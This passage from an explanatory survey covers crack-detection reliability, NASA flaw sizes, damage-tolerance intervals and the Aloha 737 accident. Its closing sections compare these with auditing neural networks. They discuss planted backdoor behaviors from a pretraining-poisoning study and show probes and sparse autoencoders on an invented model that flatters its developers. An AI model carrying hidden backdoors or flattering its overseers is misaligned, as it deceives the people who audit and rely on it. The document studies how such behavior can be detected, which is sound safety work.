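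Poorly chosen crack sizes can waste a large sample. Putting all 60 cracks in a narrow band around a50, between 0.17 and 0.23, raised a90/95 to 0.386, which is worse than the result from 30 well-spread cracks. The best range ran from sizes with a POD of about 3% to sizes with a POD of about 97%, and extending it in either direction made the result slightly worse. To plan a good trial, engineers therefore need a rough estimate of the POD curve, which they can get from a pilot trial or a physical model of the inspection.

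### NASA's standard flaw sizes

Testing every inspector is expensive, so NASA has published a table of standard flaw sizes for common methods. Designers assume that flaws of these sizes could be present in a part after inspection. Engineers had long understood the sizes as a90/95/95 values, meaning that 95% of certified inspectors would achieve 90/95 at the listed size. Inspectors who rely on the table need training and certification but no POD test of their own.

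Parker and colleagues tried to trace the table's origins and found that most of the sizes did not meet that description. The main source was a 1973 study by Bishop for the Space Shuttle, in which five to seven inspectors per method, from three facilities, examined 420 fatigue cracks in 164 aluminum specimens. It was the first known attempt to estimate what a large majority of inspectors could find, but it had serious faults.

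Bishop's study had no unflawed specimens, so nobody could estimate the false-call rate. The makers had also chemically etched every specimen before the inspections, removing about 0.02 to 0.05 mm of metal. After the heavier etching, many cracks were visible to the naked eye. Etching especially improved radiography, but NASA's standard does not require it before an X-ray inspection.

The statistical method overstated how well the inspectors detected cracks. Bishop listed the cracks in order of size, took the longest run that satisfied a rule like 29 out of 29, and recorded the smallest crack in the run as the inspector's a90/95. The rule is valid only when every crack in the group has the same POD, but one eddy-current inspector's run included cracks from 0.43 mm to 4.5 mm deep, so hits on the deep cracks made up for misses on the shallow ones. In 9 of the 24 individual analyses, no run satisfied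 the rule, and Bishop extrapolated by a method that Parker and colleagues could not fully reproduce.

Bishop also made an arithmetic error in the penetrant results, taking the square root of the wrong number and reporting a crack area of 6.2 mm² instead of 2.6 mm². When Parker and colleagues reanalyzed the data by the handbook's methods, they got 5.6 mm². Bishop's mistake happened to cancel most of the error from the grouping method, so the penetrant size based on the 6.2 mm² figure is the one they found sound.

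Their reanalysis also showed how much the inspectors differed. In eddy-current inspection, the best one had an a90/95 of 0.48 mm and the worst 1.8 mm. Some of the gap may reflect equipment, since two facilities used automated scanning and the third scanned by hand. Parker and colleagues then estimated what share of certified inspectors would reach 90/95 at the sizes in NASA's table:

| Method | Standard flaw size for a surface crack | Inspectors expected to reach 90/95 |
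|---|---|---|
| Radiography | 70% of the thickness deep | 50% |
| Penetrant | 1.9 mm deep, 3.8 mm long | 95% |
| Penetrant | 0.6 mm deep, 6.4 mm long | 51% |
| Ultrasound | 1.7 mm deep, 3.3 mm long | 42% |
| Ultrasound | 0.8 mm deep, 7.6 mm long | 45% |
| Eddy current | 1.3 mm deep, 2.5 mm long | 85% |
| Eddy current | 0.5 mm deep, 5.1 mm long | 17% |

Only one of the seven sizes reaches 95%. Parker and colleagues found no trials supporting the rest of the table, including most of the sizes for cracks at holes and edges, and they attribute most of these unsupported sizes to engineering judgment.

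The percentages are uncertain. They come from a handful of inspectors working 50 years ago, and the reanalysis left out two whose results were far worse than the others'. Ultrasonic and eddy-current equipment has improved since then, but no comparable study has measured by how much. The 17% for long, shallow cracks is probably too low, because the calculation used depth alone and some inspectors found longer cracks at shallower depths.

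Parker and colleagues know of no failure in nearly 50 years that anyone has attributed to the standard sizes. This record is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the detection rates were right, because the sizes are tested only when a part contains a crack close to the limit, and few parts may have had one.

The review concludes that the standard sizes roughly describe what a typical inspector can find, and that NASA had not broken its own rules, which never specified what share of inspectors the sizes should apply to. A companion volume, *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022), explains how to run new studies, each with at least ten inspectors. According to the survey, NASA's revised standard, *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023), changes how the agency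 describes these sizes.

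## How does a detection rate set the time between inspections?

A missed crack does no harm if a later inspection finds it in time. Engineers plan for this with an approach called damage tolerance. They assume that a structure already contains cracks, and they design and inspect it so that crews find those cracks before any becomes critical. They need to know how large a crack an inspection may miss, how large a crack the structure can bear, and how many flights a crack takes to grow from the first size to the second.

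### From a missed crack to a critical one

For the starting size, AFGROW gives a90/95 as the usual choice. To calculate the growth, engineers use a formula known as the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

The left side is the growth of the crack in one load cycle. ΔK measures how much the stress around the crack tip varies during that cycle, and C and m are constants that engineers find by growing cracks in samples of the metal. For a wide plate with a crack of half-length *a*, ΔK is Δσ√(π*a*), where Δσ is the range of stress. A longer crack has a larger ΔK, so it grows faster.

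Suppose each flight applies one load cycle with a stress range of 120 megapascals (MPa) to an aluminum plate. Let m be 3 and C be 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, with growth in meters and ΔK in MPa√m. These are plausible values, chosen to give round results. Inspectors can reliably find a crack with a half-length of 2 mm, and the plate breaks at 32 mm. Adding up the growth from the starting size a₀ to the critical size a_c gives the number of flights:

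N = 2(1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c) / (C Δσ³ π^1.5)

The answer is about 12,000 flights, and most of them pass while the crack is small:

| Growth in half-length | Flights |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 mm | 4,700 |
| 4 to 8 mm | 3,300 |
| 8 to 16 mm | 2,300 |
| 16 to 32 mm | 1,700 |

Finding smaller cracks would therefore lengthen the period more than using a tougher metal. The period would grow by about 6,600 flights if inspectors could find cracks of 1 mm, but by only about 1,200 if the plate could bear a crack of 64 mm instead of 32 mm.

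The U.S. Air Force's *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Operational Life Limits* (2011) sets the inspection interval at half of this period, which is 6,000 flights here. No matter when the crack's half-length passes 2 mm, two inspections will take place before the crack becomes critical. The first comes while the half-length is between 2 and 5 mm, and the second while it is between 5 and 32 mm.

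The margin also covers errors in the calculation. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth* gives this as the reason a structure must last longer than the planned interval. If the real stresses in the example were 10% higher, the crack would take only about 8,700 flights to become critical, and fewer than half of such cracks would get a second inspection. Tiffany and colleagues report an error of this kind. After the Dan-Air crash at Lusaka, test flights showed that opening the speed brakes on landing loaded the tail much more severely than the designers had assumed.

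### Where the first inspection comes from

Before the first in-service inspection, the planner has to assume a flaw left over from manufacture. A U.S. Air Force study of 12 aircraft fleets in the late 1960s found that more than 56% of fatigue cracks had started at material or manufacturing defects. There were too many kinds of defect to model individually, so the Air Force used a 0.05-inch (1.3 mm) corner crack to represent all the defects a fastener hole might have. Tiffany and colleagues note that engine makers usually start from the results of POD trials instead.

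The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, later proposed to base the timing of an airliner's first inspection on a similar "rogue flaw", a defect that factory inspectors miss. Many commenters objected that this would bring expensive inspections forward without making aircraft much safer. The final rule, FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), limited the method to structures with no backup member and to those where a partial failure might go unnoticed until the rest failed.

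Sometimes the calculation leaves no workable interval. On the F-5 fighter, the crack that broke a wing in 1970 became critical at about 5 mm long. The Air Force introduced inspections based on damage tolerance, but more wings failed in the mid-1970s, and it finally had the wing redesigned with lower stresses and a tougher alloy. On the KC-135 tanker, the smallest crack inspectors could detect was nearly as large as the critical one, and each wing had thousands of fastener holes to check. The Air Force replaced the lower wing surface. For the F-111, it used a proof test, loading each aircraft at low temperature every 1,500 flight hours and later every 3,000.

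If crews can't inspect a part, or if its cracks become critical before they are detectable, the U.S. Air Force requires designers to ensure that an assumed initial crack would take at least two design lifetimes to become critical.

### Several chances to find the same crack

Suppose that conditions in the hangar are worse than in the POD trial, and each inspection has only a 70% chance of finding the crack and a 30% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that two inspections both miss it is 0.3², or 9%, so the cumulative probability of detection is 91%. Shortening the interval from 6,000 to 4,000 flights allows a third inspection, which raises that probability to 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%.

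Two mediocre inspections thus do slightly better than one with a POD of 90%. The example understates the benefit in one respect, because a crack is larger at the second inspection and usually easier to find. When the 10% higher stresses make cracks grow faster, cumulative detection with inspections every 6,000 flights falls from 91% to about 80%, because many cracks are inspected only once.

The calculation depends heavily on the inspections being independent. A fastener head that covers a crack at the first inspection may still cover it at the second. AFGROW notes that cracks of the same size are not equally easy to detect. A crack that one inspection has missed is therefore more likely than average to be a difficult one. The table compares three situations in which a single inspection finds 70% of cracks. In the middle column, one crack in ten is impossible to find with this procedure,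 and each inspection has a 78% chance of finding each of the others.

| Inspections | Independent misses | One crack in ten always missed | Same cause at every inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 86% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 89% | 70% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 90% | 70% |

Three inspections would all miss 27 cracks per thousand in the first situation, 110 in the second and 300 in the third. A trial that inspects each crack once can't distinguish these situations, because the detection rate is 70% in all of them. If two inspectors examined every crack separately, both would miss 9%, 14% or 30% of the cracks, depending on the situation. Even that would not reveal a cause of misses that is absent from the trial, such as sealant that covers the real part but not the specimens.

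People can also be a shared cause of misses across inspections. Tiffany and colleagues report concern that inspectors become complacent after repeatedly finding nothing. A different inspector, probe or method may help if it doesn't fail under the same conditions.

More frequent inspections can't help at a place nobody has thought to inspect. Tiffany and colleagues conclude that damage-tolerance rules would have required at least two inspections of the highly stressed area in the F-15C before the 2007 accident if engineers had known about it.

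The detection rate a fleet needs also depends on how common cracks are. Under the Air Force standard that Tiffany and colleagues describe, a risk of catastrophic structural failure up to one in 10 million per flight is acceptable for long-term use, and a risk above one in 100,000 is not. Suppose that one aircraft in 1,000 develops the example crack and that three independent inspections together miss 2.7% of such cracks. Averaged over the 12,000 flights, the risk is about two in a billion per flight. If one aircraft in ten develops the crack, the same inspections leave a risk of about two in 10 million, which is above the limit for long-term use. If every miss had a common cause, so that a crack missed once was missed all three times, the risk would be 25 in 10 million.

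The U.S. Air Force's original plan, from the early 1970s, set no operational limit on an aircraft's life. The Air Force expected inspections to keep aging aircraft safe until cost forced their retirement or repair. By 2011, it was questioning whether crews would identify every critical location, carry out every inspection and find every crack in time. It now advises setting an operational limit at the point where cracks have become so common that the risk of missing a dangerous one is unacceptable.

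### How damage tolerance became a requirement

The U.S. Air Force lost five B-47 bombers between March 13 and April 15, 1958, and responded with a program based on "safe life". Engineers assumed that a new structure had no flaws, tested it for four times its intended life, and relied on that margin. On December 22, 1969, the Air Force lost an F-111 to a forging flaw, which showed the weakness of this assumption. It abandoned safe life and issued detailed damage-tolerance requirements on July 2, 1974. Tiffany and colleagues credit these requirements, along with a reassessment of every existing fleet, with greatly reducing losses from structural failure.

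Airliner manufacturers took a different approach. After two Comets broke up in 1954, they adopted "fail-safe" design, in which neighboring members carry the load if one breaks. A 1956 US rule allowed this as one way to certify an aircraft, provided the break would be obvious. In April 1976 an AVRO 748 crashed in Argentina after cracks hidden under other metal grew from fastener holes in the wing.

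The Dan-Air 707 that crashed in May 1977 was also certified as fail-safe. A cracked part broke 100 flights before the crash, and with checks only about every 630 flights, there was roughly a one-in-six chance that one would fall in that time. Before the break, the crack had grown slowly for long enough to allow 11 checks. It would have been too small to find at the earliest checks, and the later ones would have helped only if crews had used a method that could find it. Damage tolerance relies on inspections during this longer period of slow growth.

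The FAA was already revising its rules when the Dan-Air crash happened. It had announced a review on November 18, 1976, and held a conference on the proposals on March 15–17, 1977, two months before the crash. *Damage-Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure*, guidance the FAA issued on September 28, 1978, explained that the revised rule required damage tolerance unless it was impractical, as it might be for landing gear. Manufacturers had to base their inspection programs on how fast damage grows from the smallest detectable size to the largest size the structure can withstand.

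According to FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, a later rule on repairs and alterations, the damage tolerance requirement has applied to new airplane types since 1978, and operators of most large transports have had to carry out such inspection programs since the 1980s. Damage tolerance came before the 1988 Aloha Airlines accident, which led to programs for aging aircraft and eventually to FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), a rule on widespread fatigue damage.

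Tiffany and colleagues support damage tolerance but think the 1978 revision made a serious mistake by leaving out the explicit requirement for fail-safe design. They write that the committee overseeing the revision meant to add inspections to fail-safe design and omitted the requirement by accident. On the KC-135, cracks ran out of control 28 times without causing a catastrophic failure, because the rest of the wing carried the load. Fail-safe design still protects the aircraft when every inspection misses a crack for the same reason.

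### Does a neural network offer a second chance?

A hidden behavior does not grow between inspections, and if auditors run a white-box tool twice on the same weights, with the same inputs and settings, they will normally get the same result. In that case, a tool that finds 70% of behaviors in one scan will still have found 70% after ten, as the last column of the table shows.

Repeating an audit can reveal more if the audit involves chance, for example when the auditor writes new prompts each time. A second tool can also help if it misses different behaviors from the first. But the auditors could do all of this on the same day. Waiting helps inspectors find a crack because one that was too small to detect at one inspection may be large enough at the next. With an unchanged network, waiting helps only if better tools or new information become available in the meantime.

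Auditors also have no way to calculate how long they can wait between audits. Hidden behaviors have no known equivalent of da/dN and no established critical size. A behavior may cause harm the first time a matching input arrives, which could be the day the model is released. Auditors therefore can't use the number of days or conversations since the last audit to schedule the next one, as inspectors use the number of flights for a crack.

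The closest counterpart to crack growth occurs during training, when the weights do change. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which auditors could inspect in turn. If a behavior became detectable long before it became dangerous, auditors would have several chances to find it and could measure the inspection interval in training steps. They would first need to know how quickly behaviors grow and whether growth is steady from pretraining, when a network learns to predict text, to fine-tuning, which turns it into an assistant.

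There is little evidence of steady growth so far. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that a planted behavior was rare after pretraining, but that their largest model, after fine-tuning, showed it at least once in 32 tries on 92% of test prompts. One planted behavior can't establish a general pattern, but it shows that a low rate at one checkpoint is a poor guide to the rate at the next stage. A white-box tool might detect such a behavior in the weights before it appears in the replies. Researchers would have to test the tool on a series of checkpoints from many models to find out how much warning that gives.

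Until they have done so, developers have no calculated interval that would justify skipping an audit after an update. They also can't count on a later audit to catch what an earlier one missed. If one audit finds 70% of the behaviors in a model, they can plan on finding only 70%, even if they repeat the audit.

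## Why did inspections miss the cracks on Aloha Flight 243?

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet from Hilo to Honolulu when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant overboard. The pilots landed on Maui, and the other 94 people on board survived, eight of them with serious injuries.

Searchers never found the missing section, so the US National Transportation Safety Board had to use the remaining structure and the aircraft's history to work out where the failure began. In a letter to the airline, NTSB (1989) placed the origin at S-10L, a lengthwise joint on the left side named after the stiffener beneath it. A passenger had noticed a crack in that joint while boarding but did not tell the crew.

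The official probable cause was that Aloha's maintenance program failed to detect the damage. The evidence mostly supports blaming the program rather than the instruments, although cracks of this kind can be too small for an instrument to find.

### A row of cracks in a failing joint

The FAA's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711* describes the joint between skin panels. Each panel overlapped the next by about three inches. Boeing fastened the overlap with adhesive and three rows of rivets, intending the adhesive to carry the load from cabin pressure. The adhesive cured at room temperature, so workers had to keep it on dry ice until shortly before use. Condensation, poor surface preparation and early curing left some areas weakly bonded or not bonded at all. Moisture then seeped in, and corrosion enlarged the gaps.

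Where the adhesive failed, the rivets carried the load. The recess for each rivet head went all the way through the upper skin, leaving a sharp edge where stress was high. Neighboring holes carried similar loads on every flight, and cracks grew at many of them. Engineers call this multiple-site damage. It becomes widespread fatigue damage when the cracks are large enough and close enough that the structure no longer has its required strength.

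Such cracks can take most of an aircraft's life to appear. In *Practical investigation of aircraft pressure cabin MSD and corrosion* (2001), Wanhill, Hattenberg and colleagues examined joints from several aircraft types. They estimated that the first cracks in a BAC 1-11 with 75,158 flights had begun to grow steadily after roughly 50,000. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights. In the joints they examined, cracks usually started where the two sheets touched, close to a rivet hole, so they could not be seen from the outside.

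Boeing had also fitted tear straps, bands meant to stop a crack and make the skin flap open, releasing the pressure safely. Tests and service experience seemed to confirm that this would happen. Engineers who drew up extra inspections to bring damage tolerance to older airliners therefore left out the thin fuselage skin, because they expected damage there to be obvious. The NTSB concluded that cracks at many holes, straps that had come unbonded, or both had removed this protection on the Aloha aircraft.

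### What the inspectors could have found

Airlines first reported corrosion in the joint in 1970, and Boeing stopped building it in 1972. In 1974 Boeing advised airlines to inspect existing joints for fatigue cracks, before anyone had observed such cracks in service. By 1987 airlines had found them at four joints, including S-10R, the right-side counterpart of the joint that later failed. Boeing issued an alert that covered all the joints.

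The FAA made only part of this advice mandatory. Its 1987 directive covered the joints at S-4, left and right. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had relied on statistics showing that cracks were more likely at S-4, and had considered how much work the inspections would take. The NTSB listed the directive's narrow scope as a contributing factor. It also criticized Aloha for not checking the other joints voluntarily, since the airline had already found a 7.5-inch crack at S-10 on another 737. The directive did not require an eddy-current inspection at S-10L, so the instrument's sensitivity made no difference there.

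The joint at S-4R gives better evidence about the inspection. Inspectors saw cracks there in November 1987, and the airline made two repairs. Staff said they had also checked the panel's remaining rivets with eddy current, but the maintenance records contain no entry for that check. After the accident, a laboratory found many more cracks in the same row.

Investigators counted the ridges on five of the largest cracks and found that each had grown by less than 0.5 mm in the 2,624 flights since the November inspection. The cracks were 2.8 to 3.9 mm long after the accident, so they had been about 2.3 to 3.3 mm long when the inspection was due to catch them. Aloha's inspectors then tried eddy current on the damaged aircraft. They reliably found cracks longer than 2.0 mm but could not find shorter ones. The NTSB concluded that either nobody had done the November inspection or somebody had done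 it badly.

The 2.0 mm limit may make the procedure look more sensitive than it is in routine inspections, because inspectors who examine a wrecked aircraft expect to find cracks. Even so, all five cracks were longer than that. The procedure could not detect cracks shorter than 2.0 mm, but this does not explain why inspectors missed the larger ones. The size of the cracks at S-10L in November is unknown because that metal is in the sea.

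Aloha's schedule also gave cracks more chance to grow between major structural checks than Boeing's plan did. Fuselage cracks grow mainly with each pressurization, so the number of flights matters more than the number of flight hours. Aloha did this check every 15,000 flight hours and Boeing recommended every 20,000, but Aloha made about three flights per hour, while Boeing had assumed about 1.5. Aloha's interval therefore allowed about 45,000 flights, 50% more than the 30,000 in Boeing's plan. Short flights don't always pressurize the cabin fully, but the NTSB found that Aloha's aircraft were still aging faster than Boeing had assumed.

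The airline had split the check into 52 work packages spread over eight years, so no one assessed the whole aircraft at once. Inspectors did much of the work at night, knowing the airline had few spare aircraft and needed each one back in the morning. The inspector who found the S-4R cracks had two hours of formal training in non-destructive inspection. The planning department had put the directive in the inspectors' mailbox without explanation, although even experts at the NTSB's hearing disagreed about what it required.

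### How small cracks join

A row of cracked holes is weaker than you would expect from the size of any one crack. Suppose rivet holes 4 mm across are spaced 25 mm apart, leaving 21 mm of metal between neighbors. If a 4 mm crack grows from each side of every hole, only 13 mm is left. That 13 mm carries the load of the full 25 mm, so its average stress is 1.9 times the stress in the surrounding skin, compared with 1.2 times if the holes were uncracked.

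The stress is highest at the crack tips, where the metal yields, or stretches permanently. In thin sheet, a common estimate of how far this plastic zone extends ahead of the tip is

r = (1/2π)(K/σ_y)²

σ_y is the yield strength, the stress at which the metal starts to stretch permanently. K is the stress intensity at the tip, which is σ√(π*a*) for a simple crack of half-length *a* in a wide plate. Substituting this for K gives r = (*a*/2)(σ/σ_y)². If the stress in the skin is 30% of the yield strength, the plastic zone extends by 4.5% of the crack's half-length.

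The aircraft engineer Tom Swift proposed that two cracks join when their plastic zones meet. By then, all the metal between them has yielded and can carry little more load. If L is the distance between the two tips, Swift's criterion for link-up is

r₁ + r₂ = L

The table shows how long a crack running along the rivet row must be before it breaks through to the next hole. The tip of this long crack has passed one hole and extends as far beyond it as the small cracks at the other holes do.

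| Small crack on each side of every hole | Metal left between neighboring holes | Half-length of the long crack at link-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 mm | 470 mm |
| 2 mm | 17 mm | 370 mm |
| 4 mm | 13 mm | 280 mm |
| 6 mm | 9 mm | 190 mm |
| 8 mm | 5 mm | 100 mm |

In the row for 4 mm cracks, each hole and its two cracks act roughly as one crack with a half-length of 6 mm, whose plastic zone is only 0.3 mm. The long crack's plastic zone has to cover the remaining 12.7 mm. Small cracks therefore weaken the skin mainly by removing metal that the long crack would otherwise have to break. At 4 mm, about the size of the longest crack measured at S-4R, they reduce the length of the long crack that the skin can withstand by 40%.

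The difference is even greater after the first link-up. In sound skin, a crack that breaks through to the next hole stops at the hole's rounded edge, and a new crack has to start there before the damage can spread further. In a cracked row, the tip moves forward by 25 mm and again has only 13 mm of metal ahead of it. The crack is now longer and its plastic zone larger, so this metal breaks too, and the rest of the row can follow within a single flight.

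These calculations leave out the support from frames and tear straps, which strengthens the skin, and the effect of neighboring cracks on each other, which weakens it. They show a trend, not the actual limits for a 737. The NTSB believed something similar happened at S-10L, where many small cracks quickly joined into one or more large ones.

A careful inspection could have found the cracks at S-4R in time, because they were already detectable in November and grew slowly for the next 2,624 flights. They don't fit well with the FAA's description of such cracks in its 2010 rule on widespread fatigue damage. The FAA argued that operators can't inspect often enough to catch them, because they are too small to detect reliably at first and then grow very fast once they link up.

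### Twenty holes, twenty chances

A row of cracks is dangerous, but it also gives an inspector many chances to find one. If 20 holes are cracked and the POD at each is p, the chance of finding at least one crack is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, provided that the misses are independent. That chance is 18% with a POD of 0.01, 64% with 0.05, and 99% with 0.2, even though an inspector with a POD of 0.2 misses four out of five cracks. A behavior that leaves many faint traces in a neural network would likewise give a tool many chances to detect it, if the tool could check each trace independently.

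Finding one crack helps only if the airline deals with the rest. Inspectors did find cracks at S-4R, but the airline repaired two places and left the others.

False calls also limit what a weak inspection can achieve. If an inspector reports a crack at 1% of sound holes, a row of 20 sound holes has an 18% chance of producing at least one alarm. A row of 20 cracked holes has the same chance when the POD is 0.01, so an alarm is no evidence of whether the row is cracked. At a POD of 0.2, an alarm is more than five times as likely from the cracked row as from the sound row.

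The same person usually inspects a whole row on the same night with the same instrument settings, so misses along the row can share a cause, just as repeated misses of one crack can. Suppose inspectors do only one inspection in four properly, and in that one find each crack with probability 0.8. In the other three they find nothing, perhaps because they set the instrument wrongly or skipped the task. The average POD is still 0.2, but the chance of finding at least one crack in the row falls from 99% to 25%.

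The NTSB described several conditions that could cause inspectors to miss cracks along a whole row of rivets. The FAA's directive required a close visual inspection of about 1,300 rivets, followed by eddy-current inspection of about 360 rivets in any panel where inspectors found defects. Inspectors worked on scaffolding or on top of the fuselage, sometimes tied to the hangar rafters by ropes, while carrying a light, a probe and a meter. They can become complacent after checking hundreds of rivets without finding a crack. Tiredness in the early morning affects the inspection of every remaining rivet, and layers of paint can make a whole panel harder to inspect.

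### Testing inspectors in airline hangars

In 1991 the FAA set up a center at Sandia National Laboratories to test inspection methods for aging aircraft. One of its first tasks was to measure how reliably airline inspectors, working in their own hangars, find cracks in lap joints with eddy current testing. *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities* (Spencer, Borgonovi and colleagues, 1993) describes the plan. Because results vary so much between inspections, the team wanted the experiment to include the inspectors and their working conditions as well as the equipment.

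The experiment would be a monitored hit/miss trial. The plan listed conditions that could affect the results, including lighting, noise and cold in the hangar, the inspector's training and recent practice, the type of probe, the calibration and the written procedure. The researchers would decide in advance how to handle each one. They would also measure the specimens in a laboratory as a baseline for the hangar results.

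The center's specimens closely reproduced the joint. *Detection Reliability for Small Cracks Beneath Rivet Heads Using Eddy-Current Nondestructive Inspection Techniques* (Spencer, 1998) describes 43 panels, each 20 inches square, with three rows of rivets spaced an inch apart. The panels contained real fatigue cracks from 0.4 to 20 mm long, which the makers had grown in the upper skin before riveting the sheets together. Crack lengths were measured from the rivet's shank, so a 1.3 mm crack barely extended past the rivet's head. Two larger panels had the stiffeners and frames of a 737, and the makers grew their cracks after assembly.

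Spencer reports that differences between inspectors are a major source of variation, in how they handle the probe and how they decide what counts as a crack. Flight Safety Foundation (1996) notes that studies in the U.S. Air Force and the nuclear industry had found that inspectors' skill varied widely, and that a 1994 FAA report confirmed this for airlines. The earlier studies did not establish why skill varied so much.

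Spencer's own figures come from later trials in the center's hangar, with experienced users and equipment developers rather than airline inspectors on a normal shift. With careful settings, common eddy-current procedures reliably found cracks of 1.3 mm while keeping false calls below 1%. For smaller cracks, of 1.0 mm, results varied widely at similar false-call rates:

| Instrument | POD for a 1.0 mm crack |
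|---|---|
| Hocking FastScan | 23% |
| GK Engineering probe | 67% |
| Nortec Eddyscan | 74% |
| Northrop low-frequency array | 88% |

In most of these trials, one person used one instrument, so the figures do not separate the inspector's skill from the quality of the equipment. Spencer also found that paint often reduced detection, mainly because it made the probe harder to center over the rivet. Instruments that showed the operator when the probe was centered largely solved this problem.

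*Identifying sources of variation for reliability analysis of field inspections* notes that techniques proven in the laboratory do not always perform as well in the field, and recommends adding parameters to the usual two-parameter probability of detection (POD) curve for field data. One could cap POD below 100% to account for rivets that inspectors skip. At Aloha, skipped rivets may have mattered more than the smallest crack the instrument could detect.

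### A limit on how long an airliner may fly

In the two decades after the accident, the FAA issued about 100 directives on widespread fatigue damage. About a quarter were too urgent to wait for public comment. Most initially required inspections, but the agency later had to replace the majority of them with directives that widened the inspections or required modifications.

The FAA's 2010 rule instead required manufacturers to set a "limit of validity" for each airliner model covered. This is the number of flights or flight hours up to which the engineering data support the maintenance program. The manufacturer has to show, using tests, analysis and, where available, service experience, that widespread fatigue damage will not occur before the limit. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond it.

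Past the limit, nobody has tested or analyzed the structure well enough to know how it will behave, but that does not mean the aircraft is about to break up. Anyone who can provide the missing evidence may apply for a longer limit. Inspections remain part of the system because the FAA expected most manufacturers to choose limits that depend on inspections or modifications along the way, and it would make that work mandatory.

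To justify the rule, the FAA listed cases discovered since 1988, including these:

| Aircraft | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| C-130A | August 1994 | A wing separated during firefighting, killing three |
| L-1011 | August 1995 | The cabin lost pressure at 33,000 feet after a crack about 12 feet long opened at the rear pressure bulkhead |
| Boeing 727 | 1998 | Workers took a joint apart and found a hidden 20-inch crack |
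| C-130A | June 2002 | The wings folded upward during firefighting, killing three |
| P4Y-2 | July 2002 | A wing separated during firefighting, killing two |
| DC-9 | June 2003 | The cabin lost pressure at 25,000 feet, and inspectors found many linked cracks |
| Boeing 737 | July 2003 | A mechanic preparing to paint found cracks linked over as much as 10 inches |
| Boeing 747 | 2005 | Missing fasteners led workers to a severed fuselage frame, with cracks in the frames on either side |

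Several of these discoveries depended on luck. The 727's crack was found because a technician working nearby noticed two smaller ones, and the 737's because the aircraft was due for painting. The cases don't all support the rule equally well, because for existing aircraft it covered only large turbine-powered models in airline service. It would not have stopped the firefighting flights that accounted for all eight deaths in the table.

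American Airlines and other commenters also objected that no catastrophic accident since Aloha had been directly attributable to widespread fatigue damage, and that existing programs already addressed aging aircraft. Some argued that proper maintenance and oversight might have prevented the Aloha accident itself. The evidence from S-4R partly supports that argument. The FAA replied that the existing programs could not reliably detect multiple-site damage, and that many aircraft had already flown past the service life they were designed for.

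In practice, the limits were not very restrictive. Some manufacturers told the FAA that they planned to set them 33% to 180% above the original design goal. The agency estimated that the rule would force only one aircraft into retirement over 20 years. It based its estimate of the benefits on airlines losing fewer days of flying to emergency directives, and did not include any prevented accidents.

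## What do tools for looking inside a neural network measure?

Most white-box tools start from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. After each layer, the model has a list of these numbers, called an activation vector, for every token, or fragment of text. The small models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) had 512 or 1,024 entries in each list. A single entry often has no clear meaning, possibly because the network represents more concepts than the list has entries by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern across the whole list. Many tools therefore measure how far an activation vector points in some direction. They differ in how researchers find the direction and learn what it means.

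### One activation, two instruments

A linear probe tests for one thing that researchers have chosen in advance. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The number b shifts the total, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers need labeled examples to set w and b, some with the thing they are looking for and some without it.

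Suppose that fitting a probe to flattering and honest replies from the model that flatters Anthropic researchers gives w = (1.0, 0.5, −1.0) and b = −2, and that a new reply produces the activation h = (2.0, 1.0, −1.0). These numbers are invented, and a real activation would have thousands of entries instead of three. Then w·h is 2.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 3.5. Adding b gives 1.5, so the score is σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

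The probe is the closest of these tools to a crack detector, because it returns one number that engineers can compare with a threshold. But it can only detect something that people can already supply examples of. It may also detect the wrong thing. If every flattering example mentioned Anthropic and no honest one did, the probe could score well by detecting the company's name.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labeled examples. It learns a large set of directions f₁, f₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

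c = ReLU(Mh + b)
ĥ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The rows of M are the directions, b is now a list of shifts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …). The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second favors using few directions. With five invented directions and a shift of −0.2 for each, the same activation gives:

| Direction f | Label | f·h | Coefficient c |
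|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | praise | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| (0, 0, −1) | employers and job titles | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | legal terms | −0.2 | 0 |
| (0, −1, 0) | the number five | −1.0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | French text | −2.0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 0, −1), or (1.6, 1.2, −0.8). An auditor would see that praise and employers are active together, which is a useful hint. The squared error is only 4% of the activation's squared length, but the lost part lowers the probe's score from 0.82 to 0.73.

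Training finds the directions but doesn't label them. To label a direction, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model read texts in which the direction was active and write a description. The model then used that label to predict how active the direction would be in other texts, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For the first five directions in one layer, the scores ran from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a label about the number 5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a label that works well on one set of texts may fail on another.

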